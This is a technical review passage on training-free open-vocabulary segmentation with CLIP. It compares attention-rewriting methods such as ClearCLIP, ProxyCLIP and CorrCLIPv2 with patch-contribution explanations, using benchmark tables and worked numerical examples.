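Suppose a patch on a cat's back has probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "sofa", a patch on its face has 0.9 and 0.1, and a patch on the sofa has 0.2 and 0.8. The back patch then has a similarity of 0.87 to the face patch and 0.63 to the sofa patch. If step 4 keeps both patches, applying softmax directly to these similarities would give the face patch only 1.3 times as much weight as the sofa patch. The replacement in step 4 raises this to about 14 times as much.

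The method needs that replacement. The similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the 45% rule always keeps roughly a quarter to almost half of the patches, which is far too many for a small object. On top of ProxyCLIP with ViT-B/16, the method averages 43.3% with the replacement and 38.2% without it, compared with 42.3% for ProxyCLIP alone.

Adding the feedback to existing methods changed their average mIoU on the eight benchmarks as follows, in per cent:

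| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 27.9 → 35.8 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 19.3 → 33.4 |
| SCLIP | 38.2 → 40.6 | 29.0 → 35.0 | 29.1 → 35.1 |
| ClearCLIP | 38.1 → 38.8 | 34.4 → 35.2 | 34.1 → 35.3 |
| ProxyCLIP | 42.3 → 43.3 | 42.9 → 43.6 | 44.4 → 45.8 |

The feedback helps most where the initial attention is worst. Chi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Average scores improved consistently, but ClearCLIP's score on Context without background fell from 35.9% to 33.8% with ViT-B/16. Repeating the loop brought no further gain. One pass adds less than a millisecond to ProxyCLIP's 12.9 milliseconds with ViT-B/16.

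ResCLIP's second component is a simpler feedback step. It segments the image once, then directs each patch's attention to patches with the same label, giving less weight to those in separate regions. This step includes slow mask refinement. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu measured 3.0 images per second for the complete ResCLIP, compared with 13.7 for plain CLIP.

### Borrowing the attention from another encoder

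ProxyCLIP (2024) takes the attention pattern from another image encoder, usually DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without text or labels. DINO's patch features are much more alike within an object than CLIP's. ProxyCLIP computes the similarity between DINO's features at patches $i$ and $j$, turns the similarities into attention weights, and uses these weights to average CLIP's last-layer value vectors. It also drops the residual connection and the MLP block.

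Chi and colleagues used ProxyCLIP's code to test attention from several sources, without adding their own feedback. The table gives average mIoU on the eight benchmarks, in per cent. The value vectors come from CLIP in every row, so the comparison isolates the effect of the attention pattern.

| Source of the attention | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, query-key | 26.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
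| CLIP, query-query | 38.7 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| MAE | 36.7 | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| SAM | 40.8 | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| DINOv2 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| DINO | 42.3 | 42.9 | 44.4 |

MAE learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and SAM by outlining objects. DINOv2 is a later version of DINO. Adding a second model does not always improve segmentation, since MAE's pattern works less well than CLIP's own query-query attention in ViT-B/16.

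ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 score about three points lower than the smaller ViT-B/16 with query-query attention, but higher with DINO's attention pattern. Their value vectors are therefore at least as good for identifying what is in a patch, and their weakness is in grouping patches that belong together. The comparison between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 is cleaner, because ViT-H/14 comes from OpenCLIP and was trained on different data.

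The outlines in a ProxyCLIP mask depend on DINO's pattern, which was not used when CLIP learned to match images with captions. The mask therefore cannot show which parts of an image CLIP's classification relied on, and ProxyCLIP's segmentation score measures the two models together.

Adding a mask generator takes this further. Zhang and colleagues' earlier method, CorrCLIP, has a network called EntitySeg cut the image into regions without naming them, and lets patches attend only within their own region. A second encoder supplies the similarities inside each region, and at the end all pixels in a region take the most common label. I averaged their step-by-step results over five benchmarks:

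| Version | Average mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| ClearCLIP | 31.5 |
| Attention limited to regions | 43.5 |
| Similarities from the second encoder | 43.8 |
| Finer features from CLIP | 45.1 |
| One label per region | 49.9 |

The two steps that use the regions account for 16.8 of the 18.4 points gained. EntitySeg was trained to outline objects, so only CLIP's part of the system involves no further training for segmentation.

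CLIP still names the regions, and its naming errors limit accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues gave the extended version, CorrCLIPv2, the true outlines, it reached 91.9% on VOC with background but only 46.1% on ADE20K, so most of the remaining errors on ADE20K must be wrong names.

DINO can now label regions as well. *dino.txt* (2025) trains a text encoder to match frozen DINO features, and *Standalone DINOv3 for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation in Remote Sensing* (2026) uses DINOv3 with such an encoder to label satellite images without CLIP. On the five benchmarks without a background class, dino.txt scores 4 to 21 points lower than ProxyCLIP with ViT-H/14, so CLIP contributes substantially to the combined methods. *ActiveSAM* (2026) also works without CLIP, using SAM 3, a version of SAM that connects masks with concepts.

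### The best scores in 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared published methods in October 2026. In their table, SC-CLIP is the best method that uses only CLIP. It repairs the last layer's attention with patterns from earlier layers. CorrCLIPv2 is the best of the methods that add other models. CAT-Seg was trained on labelled masks, and Talk2DINO was trained with weak supervision instead. All figures are mIoU in per cent, and the averages are computed from the eight rows.

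| Benchmark | SC-CLIP (CLIP only) | CorrCLIPv2 (several models) | Talk2DINO (weakly trained) | CAT-Seg (trained on masks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC with background | 65.0 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 82.5 |
| Context with background | 36.9 | 51.1 | 37.7 | – |
| COCO-Object | 40.5 | 58.0 | 45.1 | – |
| VOC | 88.3 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 97.0 |
| Cityscapes | 41.3 | 59.2 | 38.1 | – |
| Context | 40.6 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 63.3 |
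| ADE20K | 21.7 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 37.9 |
| COCO-Stuff | 26.9 | 39.1 | 30.2 | – |
| Average | 45.2 | 59.6 | 46.3 | – |

CLIP alone comes within about a point of the weakly trained method, but it trails networks trained on masks by 22.7 points on Context and 16.2 on ADE20K. CorrCLIPv2 closes most of that gap, trailing CAT-Seg by 6.5 points on Context and 1.4 on ADE20K.

Besides the mask generator and the second encoder, CorrCLIPv2 uses a memory of 2.9 million object features from about 118,000 unlabelled COCO images. For each region, it looks up the 20 most similar objects and combines their features with the region's own, which is a practical version of the averaging test with true labels. The memory also holds features from a second CLIP-type model. The benefit of the memory depends on the images used to build it. On COCO-Object, the smaller version of the method scores 45.4% without a memory,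 45.3% with one built from ADE20K images and 54.6% with one built from COCO images.

Zhang and colleagues took each method's best published result, so model sizes and mask refinement differ between columns. LHT-CLIP, which is not in their comparison, has a best average of 42.9% without mask refinement. Refinement raised the scores of SCLIP and NACLIP, so LHT-CLIP may be close to SC-CLIP.

Some scores also depend on settings chosen for each benchmark. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) criticises recent methods for this and reports an average of 44.0% without such tuning. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) evaluates frozen CLIP models with several background thresholds on VOC and reports the best result.

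The ranking of trained and training-free methods changes on unfamiliar images. MESS is a collection of 22 datasets that includes medical scans, aerial photographs and pictures of cracks in buildings. CAT-Seg averages 32% on MESS, the same as ClearCLIP, which uses only CLIP. ProxyCLIP averages 36%, the best network trained on masks 37%, and CorrCLIPv2 43%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the trained networks having adapted to the 171 classes of COCO-Stuff. CorrCLIPv2's memory has a similar weakness, because COCO contains few examples of specialised subjects. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, CorrCLIP scored 12% and CorrCLIPv2 scored 6%.

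## Patch contributions and rewritten attention compared

Patch contributions and the patch outputs of a rewritten last layer use the same vectors but weight them differently. Patch contributions split up a score that CLIP computes for the whole image, while rewritten attention produces a prediction for each patch, which CLIP does not normally make.

### The same vectors with different weights

Let $u_i^h=P\,W_{VO}^{L,h}\,z_i^{L-1}$ be what head $h$ of the last layer $L$ would add to the image embedding if all its attention were on patch $i$. The last layer's part of a patch contribution ($c_i$), the attention part of MaskCLIP's patch output ($m_i$) and that of a self-self method ($s_i$) are then

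$$c_i=\sum_h \alpha_i^{h}\,u_i^h\qquad\quad m_i=\sum_h u_i^h\qquad\quad s_i=\sum_h\sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\,u_j^h$$

where $\alpha_i^h$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$ and $A_{ij}^h$ is the rewritten attention of patch $i$ to patch $j$. MaskCLIP's sum is the patch contribution with every attention weight set to 1. Self-self methods do use weights, but these come from comparing patches with each other, so the output at one position includes vectors from other positions.

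Zhou and colleagues write the output of the last layer in a convolutional CLIP as $\sum_i a_i\,F(v_i)$, where $a_i$ is the attention to position $i$ and $F(v_i)$ is its transformed value vector. MaskCLIP keeps only $F(v_i)$ for each position, while the patch contribution, as Gandelsman and colleagues define it, keeps the whole product $a_i\,F(v_i)$ separately for each head. Convolutional CLIP models have only one attention layer, so this comparison covers all of their attention.

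In a vision transformer, the link between a patch contribution and MaskCLIP's patch output covers only part of each. The patch contribution also includes what attention in earlier layers added to the class token from the same position. Only MaskCLIP's patch output includes the patch's own token, which the residual connection adds without passing it through any head.

The last layer's residual term makes segmentation worse. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, split the last layer of ViT-B/16 into its residual part and its attention output and used each to label the patches of COCO-Stuff. The residual part reached an mIoU of 0.01%, the attention output 11.6%, and their sum 4.4%. With query-query attention, removing the residual connection raised the average over five benchmarks from 27.3% to 33.7%. Removing the MLP block as well, which gives ClearCLIP, raised it to 37.5%. ClearCLIP's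 patch outputs are built only from the vectors $u_j^h$, as are the last layer's patch contributions.

### A sky patch and a dog patch

Suppose the last layer has one head, and an image has a patch of sky and a patch of dog. The class token gives 2% of its attention to the sky patch, 30% to the dog patch, and the rest to other tokens.

| Patch | Attention | Value scores: "sky" / "dog" | Contributions: "sky" / "dog" |
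|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.02 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.018 / 0.002 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.030 / 0.240 |

In the contribution map for "sky", the dog patch scores higher than the sky patch (0.030 against 0.018) because the class token's attention weight on it is 15 times as large. But each patch contributes more to its correct label than to the other one, so labeling each patch by its highest score gives the right result.

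The label is right because the attention weight multiplies all the class scores of a patch by the same positive number, which cannot change their order:

$$\arg\max_c\;\alpha_i\,\langle u_i,t_c\rangle=\arg\max_c\;\langle u_i,t_c\rangle$$

The weight matters only when someone compares different patches for the same text, as a heatmap or a threshold does.

Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap when they make masks, but this helps only partly. With "sky" and "dog" as the only classes, the map for "sky" becomes +0.008 at the sky patch and −0.105 at the dog patch, so the sky patch now scores higher. However, a second sky patch with the same content and 30% of the attention would score +0.12, and any threshold between 0.008 and 0.12 would keep the second sky patch and drop the first. This is one reason masks from patch contributions can depend so strongly on the threshold.

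### Why several heads spoil the cancellation

With several heads, a patch has several attention weights, and they no longer factor out of the sum. Suppose the sky patch's output comes from two heads, again with invented numbers:

| Sky patch | Attention | Value scores: "sky" / "dog" | Contributions: "sky" / "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.02 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.018 / 0.002 |
| Head B | 0.20 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.020 / 0.060 |
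| Sum | – | 1.0 / 0.4: sky | 0.038 / 0.062: dog (wrong) |

MaskCLIP, which adds the value scores without weights, labels the patch "sky". The patch contributions favour "dog" because head B attends to this patch ten times as much as head A. If both heads gave the patch the same attention, the weights would cancel again.

A sum over several layers has the same problem, since each layer has its own weights. The final normalisation causes another difference, because Gandelsman and colleagues divide its additive term equally among all contributions. A contribution's share does not shrink when the class token attends less to the patch, so the label of a patch with almost no attention may depend largely on a constant unrelated to its content.

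### Accounting for a score or making a new prediction

| | Patch contributions | Rewritten attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all patches | Nearly everything that attention adds directly to the embedding | No fixed relation to the embedding |
| Meaning of a patch's score | Its part in CLIP's score for the text | How well its new output matches the text |
| Usual task | Separate one named object from the rest | Give every pixel a class |
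| Usual measures | Pixel accuracy, mIoU over object and background, mAP | mIoU over all the classes of a benchmark |

The sky and dog patches illustrate the first two rows. Their contributions add up to 0.048 for "sky" and 0.242 for "dog", so this head pushes the image embedding towards "dog". Their unweighted value scores add up to 1.0 for "sky" and 0.9 for "dog". These scores describe the two patches correctly, but someone using them to explain CLIP's answer would conclude that the image is slightly more sky than dog.

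Self-self attention moves the outputs further from the embedding. The sum of its patch outputs is $\sum_h\sum_j\big(\sum_i A_{ij}^h\big)u_j^h$, so each vector $u_j^h$ is weighted by the total attention that patch $j$ receives from all patches in head $h$. The class token's attention, which determines what enters the embedding, does not appear in this sum.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to similarity maps from MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery, which compare the text with patch features that CLIP does not necessarily use in its final score. Zhao and colleagues attribute CLIP Surgery's weak deletion results to its maps, which give nearly the same high value to the whole object. The order in which the test erases pixels is then a poor guide to which ones CLIP needs most. Such maps are still good for segmenting objects.

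To measure what a weight for each patch adds to such an explanation, they also tested their own method, Grad-ECLIP, without its softened version of the class token's attention. It scored slightly worse on deletion and insertion but still better than the other methods compared. The weight therefore helps a little to explain predictions, but this does not test exact patch contributions. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), which disputes the method, notes that it treats the attention layer as a single head and ignores residual connections. With one head, the weight can change how a patch ranks against other patches for a given text, but not which label fits the patch best.

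### Patch tokens that disagree with the prediction

CLIP's image-level predictions can be correct even if its attention needs rewriting. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, distinguish methods that attribute a prediction to image patches from methods that decode the patch tokens. They tested the decoding methods on PartImageNet++, using object masks. For each image, they compared every patch token with the name of the correct class and checked whether patches on the object scored higher on average than the rest.

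The object scored higher in 2.0% of the images for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 4.3% for its ViT-L/14, compared with 98.4% for an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier. These figures come from the second-to-last layer because the loss in these models does not depend on the last layer's patch tokens. The inversion also occurs in DeiT-S/16, a classifier trained on labelled images, where the object scored higher in only 1.4% of the images, although all the classifiers tested were accurate.

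Schaffer and colleagues also prove that infinitely many sets of weights let a one-layer transformer classify optimally on a simple task. Some of these give the highest patch scores to the object and others to the background, so two networks can make identical predictions but produce opposite maps. Training on whole images does not determine which kind of network results, so the researchers question whether CLIP's patch tokens need fixing.

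Their argument is convincing for explanation, because a mask from patch outputs is weak evidence about why CLIP chose a class, whether the mask is accurate or inverted. The argument is less relevant to segmentation, where the aim is a correct mask. Their measurements also concern CLIP's own patch tokens, not the value vectors that MaskCLIP uses, which do contribute to the class token during training. And they scored each patch only against the correct class name, so a background patch that matches every text equally well would count as an inversion, even if its best label were right.

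Patch contributions add up to the same total regardless of what the patch tokens decode to, so their map should highlight a background patch if CLIP gets its answer from it. This is likely to happen with "global" patches, which attract attention from the whole image. When Wang, Yan and Kang classified images using only the outputs of such patches, the predictions matched the class token's more often than predictions from other patches did.

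### Two kinds of mIoU

Gandelsman and colleagues' 54.5% on ImageNet-Segmentation is not directly comparable to ClearCLIP's average of 37.5% on five open-vocabulary benchmarks. The ImageNet-Segmentation mean covers only two regions, the named object and the background, and the background is often large.

Suppose the object covers 30% of every image. A method that marks no pixels as the object gets an IoU of 0% for the object and 70% for the background, so its mIoU is 35%. On a benchmark with 59 classes, a method that gives every pixel the same label gets an IoU above zero for only one class. If that class covers 10% of the pixels, the mIoU is 10%/59, or about 0.2%.

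The actual results differ in scale in the same way. Even LRP, an older technique and the weakest method in Gandelsman and colleagues' comparison, reached 33.6% on ImageNet-Segmentation.

Open-vocabulary benchmarks also penalise wrong labels. If a method outlines a cat perfectly but labels it "dog", its IoU falls for both classes, because the pixels are missing from "cat" and wrongly added to "dog". On ImageNet-Segmentation, the same outline would get a perfect score. Scores also depend on the number and difficulty of the classes. With the same model and settings, ClearCLIP scores 80.9% on VOC without a background class and 16.7% on ADE20K. So we can't use the 54.5% to estimate, even roughly, how patch contributions would do on ADE20K.

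On OpenImagesV7, patch contributions scored more than 30 points below MaskCLIP with ViT-B/16, but the two results used different rules for assigning labels. The patch-contribution result depends on a fixed threshold, while the MaskCLIP result depends only on the best class name at each point. Attention weights can distort the thresholded result but largely cancel when class names are compared at the same point, so the gap is weak evidence about the vectors themselves.

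### Segmentation from neuron-attention pairs

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, by Bu and Gandelsman, comes close to a direct test. It segments PASCAL Context with RN50x16, a convolutional CLIP whose last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each neuron. One attention layer then combines these grids into the image embedding. The contribution of a patch through a head is therefore also a sum over neurons, and each neuron-head pair has its own part in the embedding.

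Bu and Gandelsman found that each pair writes along nearly a single direction in the shared image-text space. When they replaced every pair's contributions with their projections onto one direction, plus an average, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. One direction per neuron, without the split by head, gave 66.9%. They can therefore match pairs with class names, and they segment images in three steps:

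1. For each class, rank the neuron-head pairs by the cosine similarity of their directions to the class name, and keep the top 20,000.
2. For each pair, take the neuron's activation map and the head's contribution map for the class name, and multiply them position by position.
3. Add up the products. Each position gets the class with the highest total.

If $Z^{n_r}$ is the activation map of the neuron in pair $r$ and $L^{h_r}$ is the contribution map of its head, the score map for a class is

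$$\hat L=\sum_{r=1}^{20000} Z^{n_r}\circ L^{h_r}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two maps position by position. The maps fail in different ways. In one picture, the neuron maps for "dog" also highlighted a cat, while the head maps gave the dog low scores. Multiplying them reduced both problems.

Bu and Gandelsman also ran MaskCLIP and self-self attention on the same model, with the same windows and image sizes:

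| Method on RN50x16 | mIoU on PASCAL Context (%) |
|---|---|
| Neuron maps alone | 16.5 |
| Self-self attention | 22.2 |
| MaskCLIP | 22.8 |
| Head contribution maps alone | 24.7 |
| Neuron and head maps multiplied | 26.2 |

The head contribution maps beat MaskCLIP by 1.9 points. Both methods use the same value vectors, and the comparison is simpler because this model has no residual term or earlier attention layers. So the class token's attention weights did not make the labels worse overall here. The gain may not come from the weights alone. The head maps appear to be a sum over the selected pairs, so a head with more neurons matching the class name is counted more times. The lead is also small and comes from a single model and benchmark.

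The multiplied maps score best, but their values do not add up to the class score, so they no longer explain CLIP's prediction. The exact contribution of a neuron-head pair at patch $i$ is the head's attention weight times the neuron's activation times a fixed vector. The segmentation method multiplies the activation by the head's total score, which already includes that activation.

The number of pairs also makes the result harder to interpret. The method reached 20.0% with the 100 pairs that best match the class name and 26.2% with 20,000. Since the added pairs match the class name less and less but still improve the result, the method does not work by finding a few neurons and heads that recognise dogs.

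RN50x16 is also a real example of very uneven attention. Its class token attends very strongly to the last grid position, whatever the image shows. A contribution map for any text could have an extreme value there, but the label at that position would change little if the heads' weights were similar.

These results do not carry over easily to vision transformers. SC-CLIP, which uses self-self attention, reaches 40.1% on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, whereas self-self attention was the weakest of the established methods on RN50x16. RN50x16, a convolutional model, also divides the image more coarsely, with one position per 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16.

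### What is missing for vision transformers

No one seems to have published a test that labels every patch of the open-vocabulary benchmarks by a vision transformer's patch contributions and compares the result with MaskCLIP or ClearCLIP. In LHT-CLIP, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu split each patch's attention output by head with the same algebra as Gandelsman and colleagues, but they use the heads only to group patches, not to label them.

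Wang, Yan and Kang tried adding the class token's attention to the query-query attention of the last layer. This did worse than adding earlier layers' attention between patches, and they suggest that it makes the patches too similar. This is plausible given the formula for $s_i$, because adding the same attention pattern to every patch adds the same vector to every patch output, which favours the same classes everywhere. In a patch contribution, the class token's attention instead scales each patch's own vector.

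A direct test would need little new computation, since one run of the encoder provides the class token's attention and the value vectors of every layer. The patches could be labelled in three ways: with the last layer's value vectors unweighted, with the same vectors weighted by the class token's attention, and with contributions from the last four layers. Comparing the first two sets of labels would show how often the heads' different weights change a label, and comparing the last two would show whether the earlier layers help. On benchmarks without a background class, none of the three would need a threshold.
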